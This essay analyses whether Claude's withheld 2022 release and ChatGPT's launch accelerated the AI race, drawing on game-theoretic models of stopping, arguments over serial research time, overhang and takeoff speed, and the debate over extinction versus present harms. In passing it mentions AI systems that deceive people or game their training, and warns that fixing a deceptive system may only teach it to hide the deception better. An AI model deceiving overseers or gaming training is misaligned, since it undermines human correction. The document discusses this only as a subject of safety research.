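Anthropic trained the first version of Claude early in 2022 but did not release it. In a February 2026 podcast interview, reported in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Amodei said the company worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Anthropic felt free to launch Claude once another company had started the race, he said, and did so a few months after ChatGPT. He called the decision to hold Claude back "very commercially expensive", because Anthropic gave up the lead in consumer AI, and said that "probably the world gained a few months".

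*Decoding Intentions* had already praised this decision as a costly signal. In its terms, Anthropic bore an installment cost, which the sender incurs over time and cannot recover. Anthropic did fall behind, and according to Reuters it spent about three years catching up with OpenAI.

But word of Claude got out. In an online discussion of Anthropic's conduct, one participant gave about a 30% chance that OpenAI had built ChatGPT in substantial part because someone saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude. The Reuters account makes this much more likely. If rumours of Claude brought ChatGPT's release forward from March 2023 to November 2022, then Anthropic's project helped start the race that its restraint was meant to prevent.

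Whether the world gained or lost a few months therefore depends on what Anthropic would have done instead. If it had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the boom might have begun several months earlier, and Amodei's claim is fair. If it had never built Claude, or had kept it completely secret, OpenAI might have waited for GPT-4, and the boom would have begun about fifteen weeks later. Another participant in the same discussion ranked the options from best to worst for slowing AI down as building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, demonstrating it, and releasing it. Anthropic ended up in the middle of the list. It deserves credit for not doing something worse, at considerable expense to itself, and OpenAI still chose to launch ChatGPT.

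Amodei had recommended a similar approach before. Hao writes that in 2019, when Amodei directed much of OpenAI's research, he argued that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. The lead was meant to give careful people time. Researchers at Google, Meta and several Chinese companies then saw from GPT-3 what scaling could do, even if their bosses were slower to see it. Holding a model back protects the public from that model, but it does much less to stop other companies from building their own once they know or suspect that it works.

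In April 2026 Anthropic held back another model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could carry out cyberattacks. This time the company was open about it. *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic published a 244-page system card and gave selected partners access so that they could strengthen their defences before other developers had a similar model. This openness avoids rumours, but it does so by showing every competitor what is possible.

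### What a race consists of

"Race dynamics" is a vague charge, as people in AI safety noticed in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and some users thought it was better than ChatGPT. One participant in the debate proposed dropping the phrase and asking exactly what a rival would do differently.

OpenAI might release its next model sooner. If it brought the release forward by three months, it would have to take that time from the main training, the later training on people's ratings, safety testing or product work. A company can't beat a strong rival if it cuts training, so the time is more likely to come from testing and product work. The contributor did not expect this to be catastrophic for the next model, but feared that it would set a precedent for later ones. A botched release might also cause a backlash and lead to more testing.

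Google's green lane and OpenAI's two-week sprint both fit this description closely. The contributor doubted that Claude 3 would make OpenAI hurry, and pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March, or "Pi Day", which suggests its schedule had some slack. The Reuters account is evidence on the other side, since a rumour alone seems to have moved a launch by months. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI evaluation company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet that OpenAI will soon follow, and vice versa.

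A rival might also move resources from safety to capabilities. The contributor thought a company was unlikely to move its alignment researchers to capabilities work, because the two groups have different skills and motives. Future chips and hires are easier to redirect. Such a shift is hard to detect from outside because companies don't announce decisions not to expand their safety teams. The closest thing to direct evidence after ChatGPT is Jan Leike's complaint that his team at OpenAI struggled to get computing power, but the company had promised that computing power only after the boom began.

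Finally, a release can leak know-how. Competitors may read what the company publishes, or work out details of the model by sending it carefully chosen queries. Often they only need to learn that something can be done, and hundreds of capable people will then try to work out how. ChatGPT revealed few technical secrets, because OpenAI had described the RLHF method months earlier and was already selling similar models. But it did reveal a commercial secret, that ordinary people wanted to talk to a language model. The rumours about Claude seem to have had a similar effect on Altman, on a smaller scale.

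The contributor argued that leaks don't belong under race dynamics, since a competitor who learns a trick will build powerful AI sooner but need not be any less careful about it. The distinction matters because reducing leaks can make the race worse. A company can reduce leaks by being more secretive, but then its rivals have to guess how far ahead it is, and they may guess too high.

### When would rivals stop?

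The heads of the companies don't quite believe that racing simply follows from competition. If it does, there is little point in blaming any particular release for it. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

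*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and asks why such an agreement is so hard. The two economists, from MIT and Columbia, imagine two firms that develop a technology at the same speed. Each can stop at any time but cannot start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm is still developing, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

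Each firm compares two rates. Call *m*(*t*) the proportional rate at which its profits would grow if it carried on while an equally advanced rival stood still, and *λ*(*t*) the rate at which disaster threatens. The firm wants to continue as long as

*m*(*t*) > *λ*(*t*)

Suppose, for illustration, that another month of development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 3% and carry a 1% chance of disaster. The firm will keep going, whatever its rival does. If the chance of disaster rises to 4%, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. From then on, both firms would prefer to stop together, and their difficulty is coordinating.

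Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm can see at once when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither goes past the point where the two rates meet. The first to stop can count on the other to notice and follow. Competition may still take them further than a monopolist would go. With the values from one of the paper's examples, a firm without a serious rival would stop after about 1.9 units of development time, while two evenly matched firms could go on to about 3.5.

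The danger is greater when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped racing. The firm that stops first stands still while its rival moves ahead, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. If that takes too long on average, a race that neither firm ever stops becomes self-sustaining, and disaster is then certain. Faster news rules this out, but each firm would still prefer to stop second.

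Trust matters when a firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh assume here that the risk is already high enough for both firms to want a joint stop. With little trust, every equilibrium (a combination of strategies that neither firm wants to abandon) ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms might stop immediately or race until disaster, and both outcomes are equilibria. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever, and the probability shrinks roughly with the square of the odds a firm places on its rival being rational.

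More transparency doesn't always help. When trust is middling and news travels somewhat faster, each company loses little by waiting to see whether its rival really stops, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first is safe only when news travels faster still. Inspections are most useful to firms that already partly trust each other. Clark, in *Import AI 468*, takes the lesson to be "trust, but verify" and draws a parallel with nuclear arms control. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he has an interest in how the companies apply it, but his reading is reasonable.

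The model supports the claim that racing was unavoidable in 2022, but for a different reason from the one people usually give. GPT-3.5 could do little harm, so companies had no reason to think that the next step would destroy them, and they stood to make a great deal of money by continuing. In the model, each firm in that situation develops as fast as it can, however much it trusts the other. The model doesn't support the stronger claim that companies must keep racing once they can see the danger. Whether they do depends on trust and on how quickly they find out what their rivals are doing, and people can change both.

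ChatGPT may also have moved the stopping point. The more a firm's profits grow with better technology, the more risk it will accept before it stops. In the same example, making the profit incentive a quarter stronger would move the stopping point for two evenly matched firms from about 3.5 to about 4.0, where the risk would also be a quarter higher. ChatGPT showed every large technology company that a better language model could be worth a fortune, though GPT-4 would probably have shown them the same by the spring.

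Both firms in the model have to stop for good, which nobody proposed in 2026. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, wrote a second model after the company heads called for slower development that September. In this model, firms can choose any speed and change it at will. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, and disaster threatens only when the most advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Of the two outcomes, racing and keeping pace with safety research, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low. Both are equilibria when the risk is intermediate, and only keeping pace is when the risk is high.

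Two level firms gain at least as much from keeping pace together as from racing together when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

where *α* − *β* is the rate at which both firms' profits grow if both race, and *λ* is the constant risk that would be as costly to them as the rising one they would actually face. Say that racing raises profits by 20% a year and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. The risk of disaster then has to be at least 10% a year before restraint pays. That is an alarming number. It is so high because these firms care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if they also counted the losses to everyone else.

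In this second model, hidden progress makes restraint harder. If rivals learn of a firm's progress only after a delay, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. OpenAI faced a mild version of this problem in 2022, when it could not see what Anthropic had built or what it planned to do with Claude, and acted on a rumour. Had Altman known that Anthropic did not intend to release its chatbot, he might have kept to the plan to launch in March, but he might equally have seen an open market and launched early anyway.

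Both models include only two firms and assume that everyone agrees on how dangerous the technology is at each stage. Real companies disagree sharply about the danger, so a firm that thinks the risk is tiny will look "crazy" to a more worried rival even if it is rational.

By the autumn of 2026 the companies agreed that development should slow down, but ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that actually slowing down would be harder. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside each company, which he compares to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks, and he considers them the key step for verifying any promise. He also warns that some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and would need the government's support. The evaluators might provide enough transparency, but trust is scarcer. At a summit in India that February, the prime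 minister asked the executives on stage to join hands, and Altman and Amodei, who were standing next to each other, would not. The same month, Tech Newsday reported that Anthropic had removed a binding commitment to halt development from its own safety policy.

The bad feeling between the two men is older than ChatGPT, since Amodei left OpenAI in 2020. But the events of 2022 gave every company a practical reason to be wary of slowing down first. Anthropic held back its chatbot, OpenAI heard about it and rushed out ChatGPT, and Anthropic spent three years catching up.

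## How much is extra time to prepare worth?

If ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward, whether by four weeks or a year, the harm depends on what people would have done with that time. Some alignment researchers think that every year before AGI counts and that no amount of money or staff can make up for a lost one. Others expect most of the useful preparation to happen near the end, when they can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, so losing a month in 2022 doesn't concern them much. People who agree on how much the release sped up AI can therefore still disagree about whether it mattered.

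### Work that extra people can't speed up

In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of MIRI uses a toy model to explain why a lost year might be irreplaceable. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of those in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four projects that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If somebody brings it forward by two years, the 25-year projects can't be finished and everyone dies, even if that person also completes the other 900 person-years of work.

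Soares thinks the scarce resource is serial time, meaning time for work that has to happen in sequence, and that conceptual work needs the most of it. He finds it hard to imagine general relativity without somebody going away to think for several years. Sciences also often build on slightly wrong ideas until younger people learn enough from them to replace them. By contrast, a thousand people can study the behaviour of present models at once. He therefore rejects the common defence that research advancing both alignment and capabilities is worthwhile if it yields two units of alignment progress for every unit of capabilities. He thinks researchers who say this are usually giving up serial time for progress that could come from adding more people.

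One reader objected that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, where extra people help least, whereas engineering goes much faster with more people, as it did in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve. The alignment research of 2026, such as tests for reward-seeking and tools for translating activations, looks much like engineering, which slightly supports the objection. But Soares would say that this was always the easy part of alignment to staff.

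His numbers also make the loss look all or nothing, because he fixes the dates when AGI arrives and when the slowest project finishes. Nobody knows either date. If the research is equally likely to finish at any point from ten years too late to ten years early, bringing AGI forward by four weeks has about a 0.4% chance of turning success into failure, and bringing it forward by a year has a 5% chance. A release that helped safety in other ways could plausibly make up for a 0.4% chance of extinction, dreadful as that is, but a 5% chance would be much harder to make up for.

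In *"Endgame Safety" for AGI*, Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, accepts that people can do some safety work only at the last moment, when they have real AGI code to check, but denies that this is a reason to reach that moment sooner. He argues that bringing it forward by some number of years is like making every safety researcher hibernate for that long and then go back to work. They would do the same late work either way, and would lose whatever they could have done in the meantime.

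Byrnes's comparison holds unless starting the last stage early makes it go better. He also discusses that possibility, and most serious arguments for hurrying depend on it.

### When does useful preparation begin?

Paul Christiano expects the great majority of effective safety work to come when researchers have systems much closer to being dangerous. Such systems can deceive people or game their training, so researchers can study these problems instead of guessing about them. In a later footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he guesses that his own early work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He doesn't regard advancing a ChatGPT-style awakening by a week as a major harm, partly because people were doing so little each week in 2018 to reduce the risk.

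The discussion under Andrew Critch's May 2023 post included a more general argument, that the value of early models depends on whether computing power or ideas limit AI progress. If computing power is the limit, GPT-3 and ChatGPT were a warning that didn't reduce the time left to prepare. If ideas are the limit, OpenAI used up some of that time to deliver a warning that would have come anyway.

The commenter who made this argument leaned towards the second case, but the two limits are hard to separate. Researchers find many of their ideas by running experiments, and cheaper chips let them run more. An idea about how to train a model may also be of little use until somebody can afford to try it at scale.

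Another commenter replied that the lost years might not have been worth having. Before language models, many alignment researchers assumed that an AGI would think like a computer program and pursue a goal literally. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine called an "Outcome Pump" brings about whatever its user specifies, and causes disaster because the user can't specify everything that matters. A pump with a language model inside would probably interpret the request as the user meant it. Language models also gave researchers something like experimental data for the first time, and the commenter saw resemblances between the models and the human brain that suggested new approaches. On this view, most earlier alignment research was a dead end, and extra years without language models would have produced more of it.

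The first commenter accepted the point and restated it in terms of two dates, when researchers can start making real technical headway and when AGI arrives. Useful preparation happens between them, and OpenAI moved both. If AGI might otherwise have come with no language models before it, OpenAI may have created preparation time. But the commenter also expected language models to come a fairly predictable time before AGI. If that gap is 15 years, getting language models five years early also brings AGI forward by five years. Researchers still have 15 years with language models, but they lose five years of the older kind of research.

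MIRI's own account of its failed programme supports the view that the older research was worth little, but RLHF counts against that view. Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015, and OpenAI had it working in 2017, before the large language models. Researchers could also learn something without the largest models. *Are short timelines actually bad?* points out that much early work on the insides of models used transformers so small that the essay's author could run them on a laptop.

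The dead-end argument also defends OpenAI's bet on scaling much better than it defends the launch. By November 2022 researchers had been able to work with GPT-3 for more than two years, so their useful preparation time had already begun. Releasing ChatGPT could hardly have started that time earlier, but it could have shortened it. Anyone defending the launch has to argue that it improved the remaining time, either by bringing in more people or by slowing the last stage.

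### The overhang argument

People who think an early start slows the last stage usually cite overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures overhang by how much leading laboratories could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to.

Christiano applied the argument to people's beliefs and to spending as well as to chips. If everyone had kept underestimating language models, progress would have been slower for a while and then more abrupt once they noticed their mistake. He would also much rather the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a developer that has to spend $10 billion on one model will find it harder to spend ten times as much on the next. He expected effects like these to cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF.

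ChatGPT fits this argument fairly well. Christiano thinks it made such an impression because people were so wrong about what language models could do. If they were going to be shocked eventually, it was arguably better for the shock to come from GPT-3.5 than from a far stronger model.

It is less clear that a delay would have led to a jump. *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simplified models of a laboratory that stops training bigger systems for a year. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and the laboratory leaps back to it when it resumes, so the pause gains very little time and ends in a dangerous burst of progress. In the other, the laboratory continues at its old speed from where it stopped, so every later system arrives a year late and there is no burst. The truth is somewhere between the two models, and the piece doesn't specify where.

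History gives the overhang argument little support. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked at technologies that depend on one very important input, as vehicles depend on engines and large structures on steel. It found no case where progress paused while the input kept improving, then caught up quickly. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog replied that AI may be different. Most technologies are held back by a lack of research into the technology itself, and that research stops during a pause. AI may be held back by a lack of computing power, which other industries will keep making cheaper.

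*Against "argument from overhang risk"* answers that a pause in AI would also slow the hardware. Companies would have fewer customers for AI chips, so they would spend less on designing them and build fewer factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Developers would face several shortages at once when they resumed. This answer is even stronger for ChatGPT than for a legal pause, because the chips that could have produced an overhang are largely the ones that companies ordered in response to the boom. Without the boom, far fewer would have been sitting idle. The piece also treats the shortage of AI chips at the time as strong evidence against a sharp jump, since developers couldn't buy the chips they would need for one.

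Another participant in these debates worked out that using up an overhang early is clearly a good idea only if someone would almost certainly use it up eventually, and if doing so early doesn't push AI any further ahead afterwards. The release of ChatGPT probably meets the first condition, because GPT-4 was about to show everyone what language models could do. It fails the second, because investors not only put idle chips to work but also paid for new chips and data centres, which developers then used to train stronger models.

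Altman's plans make this problem worse. He had argued in early 2023 that short timelines would leave less of an overhang. A year later, in February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, Lovely predicted that Altman would never raise that much, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double what the world had spent on chip-making equipment the year before. Lovely argued that if the danger is AGI arriving when computing power is plentiful, it makes no sense to add to the supply, and he invited Altman to say so if he had changed his mind.

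Altman has a possible defence, because "overhang" can mean two things. It can mean idle or cheap hardware, which more chip factories would increase if nobody used the chips right away. It can also mean room to increase spending suddenly. A company that already spends as much as it can on chips has no such room, so heavy investment now could make later growth steadier. Some people argued that Altman's chip plans made a slow takeoff more likely for this sort of reason.

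But this defence covers only the period before AGI. Once an AGI exists, its owner can use a larger stock of chips to run more copies of it, and those copies can work on the next system. A world full of AI chips therefore seems likely to have a faster takeoff, even if every chip was already in use before AGI arrived. The case for reaching AGI before chips become abundant was reasonable enough on its own, but it is very hard to reconcile with a plan to make them abundant.

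Byrnes doubts the whole argument because he thinks the world already has far more computing power than an AGI needs, and developers lack only the knowledge of how to build one. If he is right, there is no point in hurrying to avoid an overhang, because one already exists. Much of AI's progress since he made this argument has come from very large and expensive training runs. That counts somewhat against him, though it doesn't rule out a much more efficient design.

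### Short timelines with a slow takeoff

Altman's preference for short timelines with a slow takeoff depends only partly on the overhang argument. Two writers with no connection to OpenAI tried to reconstruct the best case for this preference, though they didn't fully believe it. They conceded that long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would be better still. The argument is that the world is unlikely to get both, because a slow, continuous takeoff becomes less likely the longer AGI takes.

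Apart from overhang, the main reason to think delay could do harm is that it could make coordination harder. In 2023 only a handful of laboratories could build the most advanced models. They were all in the West, most of them acknowledged the risk, and they needed so many chips that they were easy to identify. Every year of delay might add competitors who were less careful or answered to another government. If the existing companies could agree to slow down once AI became visibly dangerous, it might be best to reach that point before more competitors appeared.

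The case also requires time during takeoff to be worth more than time before it. The two writers argue that it is, because safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems and use each generation of AI to help align the next. They add that regulators usually respond to things that already exist, and that the public would get used to strong AI by living with it. If they are right, it can make sense to give up a year now for a shorter time later.

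A commenter guessed that cheaper hardware and better algorithms contribute about equally to progress. Algorithms stop improving during a pause but hardware doesn't, so by this estimate a six-month pause would leave about three months less at a later, more advanced stage. Conversely, giving up six months now would add about three months later, which is worthwhile only if a later month is worth more than two present ones.

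The most basic objection is that nobody can choose a slow takeoff. The speed of takeoff depends mostly on how the technology turns out, whereas a company can definitely make AGI come sooner. One defender of the strategy accepted this and compared two possible worlds. If alignment is very hard and takeoff is fast whatever anyone does, humanity might have a 1% chance of surviving without acceleration and none with it. If alignment is merely tricky and overhangs matter a great deal, acceleration might raise the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, acceleration raises the overall chance from 3% to 25%.

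These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a sceptic of acceleration gains little by insisting that alignment is hard. Pessimists think success is so unlikely in the first world that hurrying lowers the chance by only one percentage point. Acceleration is then better overall if it adds more than one point in the second world. A sceptic would do better to argue that hurrying wouldn't help even in the hopeful second world, and OpenAI's history gives some support for that.

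The release damaged the conditions that were supposed to make coordination easy. It drew Google and Microsoft fully into the race and persuaded investors to fund new laboratories. One reader who discussed Altman's essay in 2023 could believe that short timelines might help coordination, but only if the companies were seriously trying to coordinate. That reader thought ChatGPT had shortened timelines and made coordination worse. More than three years later, the heads of the companies all endorsed slower development, so the hope that they would coordinate was not absurd. But by then there were more companies to persuade, and the leading ones were not far enough ahead to slow down comfortably.

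*Are short timelines actually bad?* adds the risk of a race with China, which might have been a stronger competitor if the boom had come ten years later. It tentatively agrees with Altman that short timelines with a slow takeoff were safest, but still favors slowing AI down in 2023 because takeoff had already begun. This conclusion is awkward for OpenAI because the argument for starting early is much weaker once a slow takeoff is under way, and GPT-4 had finished training before ChatGPT came out.

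A commenter on the same essay favoured the opposite combination, long timelines with a fast takeoff. The commenter was mostly worried about unsolved technical problems and about companies releasing unsafe models under commercial pressure. Long timelines help with the technical problems, and a fast takeoff leaves less time for the pressure to build. A slow takeoff would give companies more time to learn, but also years in which they could make a great deal of money from a slightly unsafe product.

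### A break-even calculation

The release may have cost researchers time, but it also brought more of them into the field. A simple formula shows how much time the extra people are worth. Let *T* be the number of years left before AGI, and *g* the fraction by which the release enlarged the field, so that *g* = 0.2 means 20% more staff. Let the value of preparation be proportional to

(staff)ᵃ × (years)

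The exponent *a* measures how much adding staff helps. If *a* = 1, doubling the staff doubles the useful work done each year. If *a* = 0, extra staff add nothing. If *a* = 0.3, doubling the staff adds about 23%.

With the release, the field has 1 + *g* times as many people but only *T* − *d* years, where *d* is the time lost. Setting the value with the release equal to the value without it gives the largest loss that the extra people can make up for:

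*d* = *T* × (1 − (1 + *g*)⁻ᵃ)

With ten years left and 20% more staff, the break-even loss is about 1.7 years if *a* = 1, about half a year if *a* = 0.3, and zero if *a* = 0. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured *a* for alignment research, though it matters more than anything else in the formula.

Soares would set *a* very low. He thinks that skilled alignment researchers don't "stack", so four times as many won't finish in a quarter of the time, because each good newcomer sets off in a new direction. A decent reply is that if researchers are trying separate approaches, only the best result matters, and a few successes are much bigger than the rest, then doubling the number of approaches can roughly double the expected value of the best result. That would put *a* close to 1. But each approach still needs a minimum amount of time to produce results, and the formula doesn't allow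 for that. In Soares's toy model, losing two years is enough to kill everyone, but with 26 years left and *a* = 1, the formula implies that 20% more staff would make up for losing more than four.

An empirical researcher would probably choose a higher *a*, since people can run many experiments at once. But *a* shouldn't be too high, because the field has too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers. For the same researcher, *T* would include only the years with useful models, and *d* only the loss of such years. Someone who believes that research before language models was a dead end can disregard the years lost to OpenAI's early bets, but not any weeks lost to the launch.

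For a governance advocate, the staff are the people who write rules and test models. *a* may be low, because parliaments keep to their own timetables, but *g* could be much larger. If the public alarm doubled the number of people doing this work, the break-even loss over ten years is nearly two years, even with *a* = 0.3. This is one reason governance advocates may be more forgiving of the release than theorists are.

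The formula is easy to misuse because *g* and *d* must refer to the same alternative history. If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4, the field would have grown anyway, about 15 weeks later. The extra people would then make a difference only for those 15 weeks, so 15 weeks replaces *T*.

| How much extra staff help (*a*) | Break-even loss if the field is 20% larger for ten years | Break-even loss if the field grows 20% just 15 weeks earlier |
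|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 years | 2.5 weeks |
| 0.3 | 0.5 years | less than a week |
| 0 | none | none |

Christiano thought the release brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, and Oliver Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. Compared with waiting until March, the extra researchers might just make up for the time lost on Christiano's estimate if *a* is close to 1, but they fall far short on Habryka's. If the alternative was several years without a capable public chatbot, the loss could be many months or more than a year. The extra researchers can be worth that much if *a* is near 1, but probably not if it is 0.3. Bringing people into the field is a benefit of the release, but it seldom determines by itself whether the release helped or harmed safety overall.

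Limits on parallel work may also slow AI down. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes what happens when AI systems take over research and development. If huge numbers of them can work in parallel without getting in one another's way, technology advances explosively. A mild limit slows the explosion, and a severe one prevents it. A low *a* therefore hurts a last-minute alignment effort, but the harm would be smaller if it slowed work on the next AI just as much. Soares and Byrnes fear that it slows that work less, because scaling up AI needs fewer new concepts than aligning it.

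### Is a late month worth more than a month in 2022?

The formula treats all years alike, which almost nobody in this debate believes. Dario Amodei thinks alignment researchers can learn far more from today's models than from those of 2023. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought many people to the subject, builds the same intuition into a mathematical model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He supposes that safety research makes moderate progress until the first system capable of AGI exists. Progress then becomes very rapid for some weeks or months, because researchers can study the system itself and use its abilities to help them. It stays fast for perhaps another year. After that the easy problems run out, and research returns to its earlier pace before becoming very slow.

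Under these assumptions it is often best to get to AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, speeding up beforehand is even worthwhile because the productive period starts sooner.

Much of the case for hurrying is ethical and has little to do with safety research. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and supposes that superintelligence could raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. His simplest calculation compares launching at once with never launching, and finds that launching increases the average life expectancy of living people as long as the risk of extinction is below about 97%. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will want to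 wait much longer. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper's online version objected to Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery, because in his model a planner decides when to operate without asking the patient.

His account of when safety research goes fastest doesn't depend on his ethics, but it is also an assumption, and Byrnes gives good reasons to doubt it. Researchers in the last stage will know more about AGI, but they will be in a hurry, because somebody less careful may be about to deploy one. They can't hire ten times as many good people overnight. New tools take time to build and test, and it takes years to persuade people of unfamiliar ideas. Even with a deceptive system to study, researchers may not know how to fix it. They may only teach it to hide the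 deception better, or they may discover that the whole design is wrong, too late to start again.

Some late work therefore depends on earlier work. A month late in the process is worth much more if the field already has trained researchers and working tools.

Growth in the field also makes late years worth more than early ones, even if the models never become more informative. *Are short timelines actually bad?* cites an estimate that technical AI safety was growing by 28% a year. At that rate it would be nearly 12 times as large after ten years, so the last year would produce about 12 times as much as the first if *a* = 1, or about twice as much if *a* = 0.3.

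But the field's growth also affects which years the release took away. If people join because AGI looks close, the field will be equally large whether AGI arrives early or late, and the lost year is an early, less productive one, as in Byrnes's comparison with hibernation. If instead the field grows at its own pace, because students need years to become researchers, an earlier AGI removes the last and most productive year. The essay's author was unsure which was true, and suspected a bit of both. The current shortage of supervisors suggests that at least the supply of experienced people grows at its own pace.

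Automated research could change the comparison again. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, one participant imagined that it begins while only OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic have the best models. If Anthropic used its share mainly for safety, perhaps a third of all automated research would go to alignment. If automated research began two years later, when five more developers who cared little about safety had caught up, the share might be an eighth. This argument for starting early assumes that Anthropic, because it was founded on safety concerns, would spend most of its computing power on safety. But Anthropic also has products to sell and rivals to keep up with, so a third was probably much too high an estimate, even with the earlier start.

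On balance, a late month does seem to be worth more than a month in 2022, perhaps several times more. That makes the launch's direct harm look small, because if a late week is worth five early ones, four weeks lost at GPT-3's level come to less than one late week. But it makes the race that followed ChatGPT look much worse. The commenters who thought hardest about timing agreed that slowing down just before the danger is far more valuable than slowing down earlier, and some warned that careful companies could waste their lead by slowing too soon. A company can benefit from a late pause only if it is willing to stop. If competition makes the leading companies skip even two weeks of that pause, the loss would be greater than that of all the early weeks Christiano thought the release had used up.

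## Did mass public attention distort safety priorities?

Many critics think ChatGPT's popularity sent extra time and staff to the wrong problems, but they disagree about which problems are the right ones. Suppose a government moves ten officials from racial bias in policing software to AI-designed pathogens. Someone who worries mostly about present harms will object, while someone who worries about extinction will say the move was overdue. A complaint about distorted priorities therefore means little unless we know which priorities the critic thinks are correct.

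### Extinction and present harms

Sarah Myers West, then managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, thought talk of extinction let companies avoid accountability. After a US Senate hearing in May 2023, she said that industry figures who talk about AGI "position accountability right out into the future" (AI Now Institute, *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*). Many speakers at the hearing had proposed licences for AI companies. West feared that these would become a formality and that companies would still face no real liability when their systems went wrong.

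She wanted people to discuss faulty predictive policing, racially biased facial recognition and misinformation, according to the AI Now Institute's *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*. In other remarks the institute collected, she called on regulators to enforce existing laws and on antitrust authorities to look harder at the few companies rich enough to build these systems.

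A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", made a similar case. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build one, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also objected that this talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) challenged this argument premise by premise. They agreed that investment had soared, but thought the simpler explanation was that ChatGPT attracted the money and the resulting progress made people worry about extinction. They also agreed that executives were prominent in the debate, but executives dominate policy discussions in the tobacco and energy industries too, where they usually play risks down. On legislation,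 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as the largest models.

Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the distraction argument was largely unsupported, though they conceded that there are some trade-offs. Cleaning bias out of a model's training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent a takeover. (Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he is not a neutral judge.)

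The Bletchley summit is better evidence for West. Three of its four roundtables on risk were on subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness together. The British organisers argued that other international bodies and national governments were already handling those problems. That is a sensible way to plan one summit, but it also illustrates West's complaint, because heads of government spent their time on future dangers and left present ones to be handled elsewhere.

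Funding doesn't seem to have followed the same pattern. On the day the summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work mostly on present harms. They may have been responding to the same public interest in AI that had made the summit possible.

Some replies to the critics rely on logic rather than evidence. *Big bang, low bar* argues, in reply to Nature, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to keep studying extinction, but West could accept this argument and still want the police to stop using faulty software this year. In TIME, two volunteers who had helped write the May 2023 statement on extinction also rejected the charge of distraction. They pointed out that most of the signatories were academics with no job in the industry, which at least makes it unlikely that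 the statement was a company ploy.

### What alarming headlines do to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim on ordinary people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in all: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

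Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat to humanity. Others read five about either AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were in the next ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table gives the average effect of the existential-threat headlines compared with no headlines.

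| What participants rated | Effect in an earlier study | Effect in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1–5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
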